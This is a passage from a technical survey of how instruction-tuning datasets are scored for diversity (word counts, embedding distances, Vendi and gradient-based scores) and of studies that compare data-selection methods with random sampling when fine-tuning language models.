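Most of the budget experiments counted prompts without measuring how much they differed, so ten rewordings of one refund request would count as much as ten unrelated questions. Correlation studies give each dataset a diversity score and test whether models trained on higher-scoring datasets perform better. The results depend heavily on how researchers calculate diversity. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, sorts current measures into those based on distances, clusters or a language model's judgment. Older measures count words, and some newer ones use a model's response to each example.

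### Counting words and intentions

The simplest measures look for repeated wording. For sequences of n tokens,

distinct-n = number of different sequences / total number of sequences

Song and colleagues' measure uses the version with n = 2. The type-token ratio applies the same idea to single tokens within one text. Self-BLEU measures how much each text's wording overlaps with that of the others, so a lower value means more diversity. These measures take little compute, but they score "Shorten this email" and "Give me the gist of the message below" as quite different, and they count spelling mistakes as variety.

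Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, counted what users wanted instead of the words they used. ChatGPT read prompts from popular instruction datasets and labelled the intentions behind each one, without a fixed list to choose from. The researchers dropped rare tags and merged those that differed only in spelling, meant nearly the same thing or almost always appeared together. This left about 6,600 tags, from which they calculated two quantities:

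diversity = different tags in the dataset / different tags in the whole collection

complexity = average number of tags per prompt

Among existing datasets, those with higher diversity and complexity tended to produce better chatbots. But larger datasets also tended to have more tags, and the responses came from different sources, so this comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from the effects of dataset size or response quality.

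Lu and colleagues built subsets of 6,000 examples from a pool of about 306,000. Each subset averaged five tags per prompt, but the subsets covered different shares of the pool's tags. The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each subset, and GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Scores tended to rise with tag coverage but were roughly flat between 50% and 90%. A random subset covered 71.9% of the tags and did about as well as one built to cover 70%. Random sampling from this pool therefore already covers enough tags that a moderate increase in coverage gains little.

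One explanation Lu and colleagues offer is that tags are not equally distinct. "Software development" and "C++ programming", for instance, overlap far more than either does with "information retrieval". MT-Bench may also be too narrow to show the benefit. It has only eight question categories, so many tags could matter to users without affecting the score.

### Measuring the distance between prompts

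Embeddings make it possible to compare meaning as well as wording. If d(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the distance between two prompts' embeddings, often one minus their similarity, the mean pairwise distance is

Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) / number of pairs

where the sum covers every pair. Nearest-neighbour distance considers only how far each of the n prompts is from the one most like it:

Σᵢ minⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) / n

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a population. They put the similarity of every pair of items into a matrix, with 1 for identical items, and divide the matrix by n. If its eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

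Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The Vendi score of a dataset with n items is 1 if all the items are identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. A dataset with a Vendi score of 50 is as diverse as 50 items with nothing in common.

If two prompts have a similarity of 1 when they share a topic and 0 otherwise, sets with different numbers of topics can have the same mean distance. For example, one set of six prompts has four about cooking, one about tax and one about chess, and another has three about cooking and three about tax. In both sets, 9 of the 15 pairs combine different topics, so the mean distance is 0.6. Their Vendi scores differ, because the non-zero eigenvalues here are the topics' shares of the set, which are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 in the first and 3/6 and 3/6 in the second.

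| Measure | Topic counts of 4, 1, 1 | Topic counts of 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 3 | 2 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.33 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| Vendi score of order 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Vendi score of infinite order | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The last two rows come from a family of scores that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduced. The score of order q is

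( Σ λᵢ^q )^( 1/(1 − q) )

The ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items. The infinite order depends only on the largest eigenvalue and is the most sensitive to duplicates. It therefore ranks the first set, where one topic takes up four of the six prompts, below the second. Which set is more diverse depends on whether a developer cares more about rare topics or balance.

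Friedman and Dieng also show that mean distance becomes less sensitive as variety increases. In a large dataset of equally common, unrelated topics, going from 100 topics to 200 raises the mean distance only from about 0.99 to 0.995, while the Vendi score doubles.

None of these formulas distinguishes useful prompts from useless ones. Replacing one of the three tax prompts in the second set with random characters raises the set's Vendi score from 2 to 2.75 and its mean distance from 0.60 to 0.73. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score together with a measure of quality.

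### Eleven older measures and NovelSum

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared eleven diversity measures with their new measure, NovelSum. They pooled about 396,000 examples from three public instruction datasets (WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat) and built training sets of 10,000 examples each. They drew some sets at random and others with methods that seek variety, such as taking equal numbers from each cluster (K-means) or repeatedly adding the example farthest from those already chosen (K-Center-Greedy). A few sets came from a single source, including two datasets outside the pool, Alpaca and Dolly. They also made repetitive sets by copying between 1 and 5,000 distinct examples until they had 10,000.

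The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B on 25. GPT-4 graded each model on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, which tests single replies. The researchers converted each result to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and added the two. For each diversity measure, they averaged its Pearson and Spearman correlations with this combined score. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the relationship fits a straight line, while Spearman's compares only rankings.

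| Measure | What it captures | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Variety of tokens within each example | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | The same, adjusted for length | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Log determinant | The volume that the embeddings span | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to the most similar example | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Cosine distance | Distance between all pairs, by angle | 0.76 | 0.51 |
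| Facility location | How well the set represents the whole pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score of order 0.5 | Effective number of dissimilar examples | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Euclidean distance | Distance between all pairs, in a straight line | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Cluster inertia | Spread around the centres of 200 clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius | Typical spread along each embedding dimension | 0.84 | 0.48 |
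| Partition entropy | How evenly the set covers the pool's clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | Distances, weighted by closeness and density | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The word measures did worst. They score variety within each example, so they don't capture repetition between examples. Sets that contained one example copied 10,000 times had a higher average type-token ratio (0.887) than random sets (0.870).

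The average distance between all pairs also does not detect repetition. Sets of 100 distinct examples, each copied 100 times, had an average cosine distance of 0.634, the same as random sets, because nearly all pairs still consisted of two different examples. Yet models trained on the repeated sets had an average combined score of −1.35, compared with 1.20 for models trained on random sets. Nearest-neighbour distance, by contrast, is too sensitive to repetition, because it falls almost to zero once every example has a copy, whether the set has 50 distinct examples or 5,000.

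The two measures that compare a set with the pool gave low scores to sets of widely separated examples, such as those from K-Center-Greedy, even though models trained on them performed well. Distance measures tended to overrate those sets and underrate ones that resembled the pool. Yang and colleagues explain that in some subjects, such as maths and code, examples with similar embeddings can contain a lot of different information.

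NovelSum tries to correct both faults:

NovelSum = Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / rankᵢ(j)) · √σ(xⱼ) · d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d is cosine distance, and the sum leaves out each example's distance to itself. The rank is 1 for the example closest to xᵢ and 2 for the next closest, so the hundredth neighbour gets a hundredth of the nearest one's weight. The density σ(xⱼ) is one divided by the total distance from xⱼ to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. If those neighbours are a quarter as far away, distances to xⱼ get twice the weight.

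The correlation depends a good deal on these settings. On LLaMA, it fell from 0.97 to 0.55 without the rank weights, 0.81 with the weights squared, 0.91 without the density factor, and 0.76 without the square root. Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum after seeing where the older measures failed on the LLaMA datasets, then obtained the 0.97 on the same datasets. The 0.90 on Qwen is a fairer test, although the pool and most of the selection methods were the same.

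### How much the 0.97 can show

The repetitive sets made up 24 of the 53 LLaMA sets. Training made three passes over the data, so a set made of one copied example exposed the model to that example 30,000 times. For any measure that detects extreme repetition, much of the correlation with performance comes from these sets, which are more informative about overfitting than about the range of prompts a developer needs. The number of distinct examples in them varies from 1 to 5,000, so they also differ in effective size.

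Response quality is another confounder for the Alpaca and Dolly sets. Models trained on them scored 0.07 and −0.14, far below those trained on random sets from the main pool, but this may be because the responses in the Alpaca and Dolly sets were worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that quality could differ and included only one run from each source.

A developer is more likely to be choosing between reasonable ways of sampling a pool. The published averages for random sampling and four other methods allow a rough check of this case. Across the five, NovelSum's Pearson correlation with the combined score is about 0.79 on LLaMA and 0.78 on Qwen. The correlation for average cosine distance is close to zero on LLaMA but 0.81 on Qwen, slightly higher than NovelSum's. Five points are too few to rank the measures, but they make NovelSum's advantage look much less certain.

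A diversity measure's correlation with performance may also depend on the embeddings used to compute it. Each model supplied its own embeddings, so switching to Qwen changed both the embeddings and the model being trained. Facility location's correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.08, and it is unclear from the study which change was responsible. The Vendi results for Qwen may also contain an error, because the published score for sets chosen by QDIT, one of the selection methods, is almost twice that for random sets, while the distance measures give nearly equal values for the two.

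The benchmarks may favour NovelSum's density factor, which gives more weight to crowded subjects such as maths and code. Three of MT-Bench's eight categories are maths, coding and reasoning. The factor might be less useful for a writing assistant, and Yang and colleagues say they did not test creative writing.

They also removed every example shorter than 256 tokens, because short ones were often low-quality and far from the others in the embedding space. That was sensible for their experiment, but in an uncleaned pool, those examples would raise diversity scores based on distance.

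Better evidence for NovelSum comes from using it to choose data. The researchers built datasets by repeatedly adding the example that contributed most to the NovelSum score. Models trained on these sets averaged 6.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 for random sets and 6.33 for the best of the other methods. They also scored highest on AlpacaEval, at 78.1 compared with 75.5 for random sets. Raising NovelSum improved the models, but the gain was much smaller than the gap between models trained on ordinary data and those trained on heavily repeated data.

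### Varying prompts and responses separately

Yang and colleagues scored whole examples, so they could not tell whether variety in the prompts or in the responses mattered more. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li and colleagues controlled prompt variety and response variety separately, using their 117,000 prompts with new responses from a single model.

One study varied diversity at three levels. At the highest level, it sorted whole texts into about 2,000 clusters by embedding and drew examples from fewer or more of them. At the middle level, a language model tagged the parts of each text, as in InsTag, which produced about 5,000 groups of tags. At the lowest level, the study controlled the number of different tokens, counting only those that appeared between 10 and 500 times, which excluded very common words and most typos and names.

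For each level and dataset size, they typically built seven sets, ranging from the least to the most diverse the method could produce, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each. A judge model compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, where a score of 50 meant a tie. The table shows the change in score from the least to the most diverse set, estimated from a straight line fitted to each series.

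| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of prompts | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of prompts | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

A wider range of topics or intentions in the prompts improved model performance by at most five points, and the gain shrank as the datasets grew. It may have shrunk partly because 30,000 examples make up a quarter of the pool, so even the least diverse set of that size has to draw on many topics. That would narrow the range of diversity the researchers could test.

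More varied tokens in the prompts made the models worse. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see familiar wording repeatedly to learn how to follow instructions. Choosing prompts for their rare tokens might also favour unusual ones, such as those with long pasted passages. Either way, a team that chose prompts by the diversity of their vocabulary would have picked worse training data.

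Variety in the response tokens had the largest effect, and that effect grew with dataset size. This makes some sense because fine-tuning trains the model only on the response. But when the researchers measured variety in words instead of the model's tokens, they found no clear benefit. If a richer vocabulary caused the effect, counting words should have worked almost as well, so the cause remains unclear.

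The judge was the same model that had written the training responses, and it may have given higher scores to answers that imitated its own. Li and colleagues checked the response-token result with two other judges and found a similar trend. Scores also rose on MMLU and LiveBench, which do not use a language model as a judge. Li and colleagues did not report the same checks for the prompt results.

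They also calculated several standard measures for all the sets of 10,000. Among the measures of prompts, Self-BLEU had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.42. For responses, token entropy had a correlation of 0.58. Token entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is each token's share of the text, and it is highest when many tokens appear equally often. In the sets of 30,000, its correlation with the score was 0.76 for responses and 0.25 for prompts.

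### Comparing what examples teach a model

Two prompts can look different and still teach a model the same thing. For example, a maths problem about a baker's flour and one about a pilot's fuel may require the same division. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore compared examples by their gradients. An example's gradient shows how each of the model's weights should change to make the response more likely. If two gradients point the same way, training on one example should also help with the other.

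Their measure, G-Vendi, takes each example's gradient from a small model that has already had instruction training. It scales the gradients to equal length, compresses each to 1,024 numbers and stacks them as the rows of a matrix G. It then applies the Vendi formula to the eigenvalues of

G·Gᵀ / n

where n is the number of examples. The dot product of two gradients thus takes the place of the similarity between two embeddings.

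To keep quality similar, Jung and colleagues had one model write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million inference problems, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 subsets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples and fine-tuned a small model on each. They tested the models on seven unfamiliar benchmarks for each subject. Before averaging the accuracies, they divided each by that of a model trained on the full pool, so that easy benchmarks wouldn't dominate. They then calculated the rank correlation between each diversity measure and this average.

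| Measure | Maths | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of reasoning skills, as labelled by a language model | 0.81 | not tested |
| Vendi score with embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of token pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |

This is stronger evidence than the NovelSum comparison because there are many more datasets and one model wrote all the examples. On unfamiliar benchmarks, 10,000 diverse examples often gave better results than 100,000 less diverse ones. Size mattered more on the test sets of the two collections that the problems were based on, where small diverse sets beat larger ones less often. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found that adding tasks kept helping on unfamiliar exam questions long after it had stopped helping on familiar tasks.

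A further experiment shows how embedding-based measures can count irrelevant variety as diversity. Jung and colleagues generated one set of maths problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people that steer the subject and phrasing. They generated a second set from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. Training on 10,000 examples from the first set gave a model score of 54.8, compared with 38.2 for the second. The Vendi score computed from embeddings was nevertheless higher for the second set, at 24.5 against 22.0. G-Vendi ranked the sets correctly, at 63.2 for the first and 51.9 for the second.

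A drawback of using G-Vendi to decide which prompts to collect is that a team must first obtain responses, because the gradient depends on them. A high score may therefore reflect varied solutions as much as varied questions. The correlation also depends on the small model used. On subsets of 10,000 maths problems, it was about 0.90 with either of two instruction-trained models but 0.77 with one that had no instruction training.

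### Tests on safety data and preference data in 2026

More recent studies have tried diversity measures on other kinds of data, with mixed results. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) examined 112 ways of generating examples to train detectors of unwanted behaviour, such as flattery and toxicity. The researchers scored each dataset on whether its examples showed the intended behaviour and were coherent. Adding a word-based diversity measure made this combined score correlate more consistently with the detectors' performance, but the correlation never exceeded 0.49.

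Other teams measure variety only within a stated target, which turns diversity into a form of coverage. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compare a dataset with a reference set and calculate two scores:

fidelity = exp( −N / κ )

diversity = exp( −(W − N) / κ )

N is the average distance from each item in the dataset to its nearest item in the reference set. W is the smallest average distance that the items would have to move to match the whole reference set, including its proportions. κ is the average distance between items in the reference set.

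Suppose the reference set is half cooking and half tax, with a distance of 1 between the topics and 0 within them. A dataset entirely about cooking has N = 0, W = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, so its fidelity is 1 and its diversity is about 0.37. Random characters would be far from everything in the reference set, so they would mainly lower fidelity, whereas they raise the ordinary Vendi score. When the researchers trained models on artificial sets of school maths problems, higher diversity scores correlated with higher accuracy, but they had built the sets to differ in diversity.

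The most direct test on preference data comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. One feature might respond to questions about burglary and another to requests for help with cheating in an exam. A language model decides which features are relevant to the task, and the measure is

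feature activation coverage = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in a reference set

The diversity measure's correlation with performance was 0.95 for toxicity detection, 0.85 for reward model accuracy and 0.72 for instruction following. Standard word and embedding measures predicted toxicity detection performance poorly.

Li, Wu and colleagues also changed coverage deliberately, by generating examples for features that the starting data lacked. When they covered 30%, 60% and 100% of the missing features, the reward model's accuracy was 68.6%, 71.6% and 74.8%, respectively. Covering more features can also mean adding more examples, but in the toxicity task, performance still improved with coverage when they fixed the total at 200 examples.

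For the reward model, the missing features were those found in 4,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data but not in the starting data. A dataset could therefore score 100% and still lack kinds of request that don't appear in those examples.

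## Contests between ways of selecting a smaller dataset

Yang and colleagues used NovelSum to choose training data as well as to score it, which added a small selection contest to their correlation study. In such a contest, researchers use each of several rules to pick a subset of a fixed size from the same pool of examples, then train the same model in the same way on each subset. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), for instance, fixes the subset at 10,000 examples and keeps the training settings and tests identical, so only the choice of examples differs.

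A comparison of selection methods needs a random subset as a baseline. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared five ways of choosing a tenth of a dataset, and on most tests all five gave better results than training on the full dataset. But their main comparisons don't include a random subset, so a random tenth might have done just as well.

Comparing a selection rule with one random draw is not enough either. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from a pool of about a million and trained Llama 3 8B on each. The average scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0. A rule that beats a single random draw by a point or two may therefore have done so only because that draw scored low by chance.

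### Difficult examples against representative ones

Many selection rules favour difficult examples, on the theory that a model learns little from what it can already do. Pandia and colleagues tested five measures of difficulty.

| Measure | An example counts as difficult when |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | the model finds the correct response improbable |
| Confidence | that probability stays low, on average, over several passes of training |
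| Variability | that probability changes a lot from pass to pass |
| Variance of gradients | the influence of the input words on the output keeps changing during training |
| Pointwise V-usable information | seeing the prompt does little to help the model predict the response |

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets, mostly about everyday situations. Random subsets did about as well as the difficult ones and were often the best of all. Han and Huang's results suggest one reason. They compared the hardest tenth of a dataset with the tenth that helped a model most as worked examples in its prompt. The two groups overlapped by 10.1% on one dataset, about what chance would produce, and by 14.4% on another.

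Pandia and colleagues suspected that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the pool. To check, they took each example's embedding from the model before fine-tuning and sorted the embeddings with k-means, which places k centres and assigns every example to the nearest one. If P(j) is cluster j's share of the pool and Q(j) its share of the subset, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

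JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(j) log( P(j) / M(j) ) + ½ Σ Q(j) log( Q(j) / M(j) )

where M is the average of P and Q. It is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the pool. Suppose half the pool is about cooking and half about tax. A subset with a 60–40 split has a divergence of about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), and one with only cooking has a divergence of 0.22.

The result depends on the number of clusters, k, so the researchers averaged over many values of k and ten random starts for each. Random subsets had the lowest divergence for every dataset, model and subset size. The correlations of −0.71 to −0.90 between divergence and accuracy come from this analysis, but each combines subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the pool can't differ much from it, and it also gives the model 75 times as much data as a 1% subset. Size would therefore produce a negative correlation even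 if composition made no difference.

Choosing data by coverage is a better test. Pandia and colleagues divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one example at random from each. On the three single-domain datasets, this method matched random selection and only occasionally beat it, though accuracy rose more steadily as the subsets grew. Taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead did not improve accuracy, and lowered it for some of the smaller subsets.

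The rule gives a cluster of two examples the same weight as a cluster of fifty, which tilts the subset towards unusual examples. The divergence is lowest when the proportions match, so the rule does not exactly minimise it. This difference hardly matters on a pool from one domain, but the tilt could help on a mixed pool by giving small domains a larger share of the subset.

The researchers then tried the rule on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which covers many domains, and trained OLMo 2 7B. The HumanEval score here is the share of coding problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

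| Share of the 50,000 | MMLU, random | MMLU, coverage | BIG-Bench Hard, random | BIG-Bench Hard, coverage | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
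| All | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Coverage beat random choice on MMLU at every size, but by 1.4 points at most. All the subsets in the study, including the difficult ones, scored between 59.6 and 62.7 on MMLU, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. Coverage and random choice scored about the same on BIG-Bench Hard.

Scores differ more between subsets on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and the case for small subsets is weaker there. With a quarter of the data, selecting for coverage scored 2.7 points higher than random selection but 5.7 points lower than training on the full dataset. With 5% of the data, it scored 4.7 points lower than random selection. Differences of several points may be noise, though, because the score for random selection fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the subset doubled in size.

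The worst results came from very small subsets of difficult examples. With 1% of the data, choosing by perplexity gave 11.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and choosing by variability gave 7.5, compared with 47.4 for random choice. Selecting by difficulty also takes more computation than the coverage rule, which needs one pass through the data and no training. Confidence, variability and variance of gradients all require training on the full dataset before choosing from it, and variance of gradients requires training on it twice.

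### Combining diversity with quality

Pandia and colleagues left response quality out of their rule. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, combined the two in a method called QDIT. Its diversity measure is the facility-location function, which comes from the problem of placing warehouses near customers:

d(A) = Σᵥ maxₐ sim(a, v)

For each prompt in the pool, the function takes the similarity to the most similar prompt in the subset, then adds up these similarities. For example, a pool might have four prompts about cooking, one about tax and one about chess, with a similarity of 1 within a topic and 0 between topics. A subset of two cooking prompts would score 4, while a subset of one cooking prompt and one tax prompt would score 5, because a second cooking prompt adds nothing.

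QDIT builds the subset one example at a time, always adding the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) · (increase in d) + α · quality

The quality rating comes from ChatGPT for the Alpaca dataset and from a reward model for the others. With α = 1, the method ignores diversity. The main experiments used α = 0.7 or 0.9.

Bukharin and colleagues chose 1,000 to 10,000 examples from each of five pools and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on them. They used Claude 2 to compare the resulting models' answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. A score of 1 means equal wins and losses, and 2 would mean winning every time. They also calculated the score for the hardest tenth of the prompts, those on which the model's answers got the lowest marks from a reward model.

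| Pool | All prompts: random | All prompts: quality only | All prompts: QDIT | Hardest tenth: random | Hardest tenth: quality only | Hardest tenth: QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, 1.3 million | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat, 1 million | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixture, 270,000 | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
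| Alpaca, 52,000 | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
| Dolly, 15,000 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

Selecting data by quality raised the score over all prompts by an average of 6.4% compared with random selection. Adding diversity raised it by another 4.2%, and more than half of that gain came from Alpaca. On the hardest tenth of prompts, QDIT scored an average of 6.3% higher than quality-only selection and did better in four of the five pools.

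Bukharin and colleagues conclude that diversity mainly improves average and worst-case performance and has little effect on the best case. The reward model's scores fit this conclusion, with a gain of 5.2% on the hardest tenth and almost no change on the easiest. Claude 2's comparisons do not fit it, since QDIT's average gain over quality-only selection in the published scores was 8.0% on the easiest tenth, larger than its gain on the hardest. The evidence that diversity has some general benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it spécifically improves a model's weak points.

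Diversity also had to be balanced with quality. When the researchers set α to 0.1, so that diversity dominated, performance dropped sharply. Taking equal numbers from each cluster gave much worse results on hard prompts, which they attributed to clusters made up of poor examples. Another variant, which skips any prompt too similar to one already in the subset, is close to duplicate removal and had the same weakness.

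One explanation Bukharin and colleagues offer for the improvement is that QDIT's subsets contained the closest match to more of the test prompts than the quality-only subsets did. For example, one test prompt asked for help with a short video. The QDIT subset included a request for a short video on nutrition, and the model trained on that subset gave useful suggestions. The model trained on the quality-only subset repeated the requirements back. Bukharin and colleagues add that the general improvement is hard to attribute to such matches.

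### A large pool and a sparse autoencoder

Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a bigger contest in *H-MSAE*, choosing 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples. Their method passes each conversation's embedding through a sparse autoencoder with features at three levels of detail. It then favours examples whose features the subset still lacks. A feature's contribution grows roughly as t^0.85, where t is its total activity in the subset, so a second equally strong example of the same feature adds about 80% as much as the first. Examples with higher quality ratings count for more, and length quotas offset the quality scorer's preference for short examples.

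The overall score gives half its weight to six standard benchmarks and half to three chat tests that a language model grades.

| Model | Random 50,000 | H-MSAE's 50,000 | All 939,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43.33 | 46.31 | 44.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.54 | 58.18 | 57.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.33 | 61.61 | 56.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.31 | 51.83 | 53.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.13 | 51.28 | 49.91 |

H-MSAE beat random selection with all five models and training on the full data with four, but two of the controls look suspiciously weak. Qwen3 8B scored 66.7 on MMLU after training on the random subset and between 77.5 and 78.3 after training on every other dataset. Even the 4B model scored 71.7 with its random subset. Mistral scored 35.3 on a science exam after training on the full data and over 72 after training on each subset. If that score had been 75 instead of 35.3, full training would have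 beaten H-MSAE by about two points.

A more careful comparison matched the subsets' length distributions, using Qwen3 4B and three runs of each. Random selection scored 56.6, selection by quality alone scored 58.1, and H-MSAE scored 58.9. Quality accounts for about 1.5 points of the gain. Feature coverage accounts for about 0.7 points, which is not much larger than the variation between runs.

The subsets themselves differ in the same way. Effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings use, was 156 for the random subset and 158 for H-MSAE's, so random selection had left very little diversity to gain. The average quality rating rose much more, from 3.85 to 4.99.

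Cui and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for combining the two. In their model of a small training step on B examples, the expected benefit is

constant + λ_Q · (average quality) + λ_D · (diversity of gradients)

In this model, poor quality is random noise in an example's gradient, which averages out over many examples. The weight on quality therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/B, while the weight on diversity barely changes. With 50,000 examples, quality would hardly matter unless the noise were enormous, yet quality contributed more in the length-matched experiment. This is probably because bad responses teach consistent faults, which do not average out. The model also assumes that every example is equally relevant to the target, which leaves out the main reason to care about coverage.

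### Large pools on which random choice held its own

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has about a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has over 440,000 conversations. Four of the methods score the quality or usefulness of single examples. The other two select for variety, which DiverseEvol measures by the distance between embeddings and ZIP by how poorly the text compresses. Each method selected 10,000 examples.

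| Pool and model | Five random draws | Four quality methods | Two diversity methods | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–58.0 | 58.8–59.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–51.8 | 52.9–53.5 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 59.7–60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.1 | 52.1–54.6 | 54.6 |

No method was significantly better than random choice, but the significance test was weak because it pooled benchmarks whose scores differ by tens of points. ZIP scored 60.5 on WildChat, higher than all five random draws, yet the p-value was 0.31. The two diversity methods beat the random average in six of eight cases, and by about half a point overall, so they may have a small advantage. ZIP needs about a week to choose 50,000 examples from a pool this size, which is a long time for a possible gain of half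 a point.

Xia and colleagues also combined the quality methods with k-means, taking the top-rated examples within each cluster of OpenHermes. Scores rose in six of eight cases. The cross-entropy method, which had favoured long responses to simple instructions, gained 3.2 points with Qwen2 and 4.9 with Llama 3. However, none of the combinations reached the average for random selection. Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality in fine-tuning data. More precisely, their result shows that clustering recovered some of the performance lost by selecting with these quality scores. QDIT and H-MSAE used different quality scores, which did help.

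Other researchers have also found that a selection method's success in one setting may not carry over to another. *Chasing Random* (2024) reports that methods that win on one combination of dataset, subset size and benchmark can do worse than random choice on another. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave each method sample questions from a target task and had it select 500 to 10,000 matching examples from a pool. The methods usually beat random choice when the subsets were small, but random choice often matched or beat them as the subsets grew. The ranking of the methods also changed when the researchers switched to another pool.

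### Random choice as a way of covering the pool

A random subset roughly matches its pool's proportions of every topic, style and length, without anyone having to measure them. If a kind of prompt makes up a share p of the pool, n random draws contain np examples of it on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). A kind that makes up 1% of the pool will therefore have about 100 examples in a subset of 10,000, give or take 10. A clustering rule can match the pool's proportions only for the differences that its embeddings capture.

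Those proportions are useful only if they suit the task. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected data from a pool of 5.8 million examples, most of them from two sources, FLAN and OpenOrca. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples and compared random selection with a balanced version that draws equally from each source until a source runs out. They also tested RDS+, which takes sample prompts of the kind a developer cares about and picks the nearest matches in the pool, as measured by the model's internal states.

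| Training data | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|
| Examples with the highest perplexity | 36.6 |
| Random | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 47.5 |
| RDS+, matching WildChat prompts | 47.8 |
| The developers' own mixture for Tülu 2 | 49.5 |
| RDS+, matching hard chatbot questions from Arena-Hard | 50.4 |
| RDS+, matching samples of the test tasks | 50.9 |
| All 5.8 million | 50.8 |

Balancing the sources, which requires no scoring of examples, raised the average by three points by improving skills that the two big sources cover poorly. Scores rose from 33.9 to 43.2 on AlpacaEval and from 25.7 to 32.2 on coding, but fell from 55.3 to 50.7 on a multilingual question-answering test. On the less lopsided pool behind Tülu 3, balancing made no difference (74.7 against 74.6).

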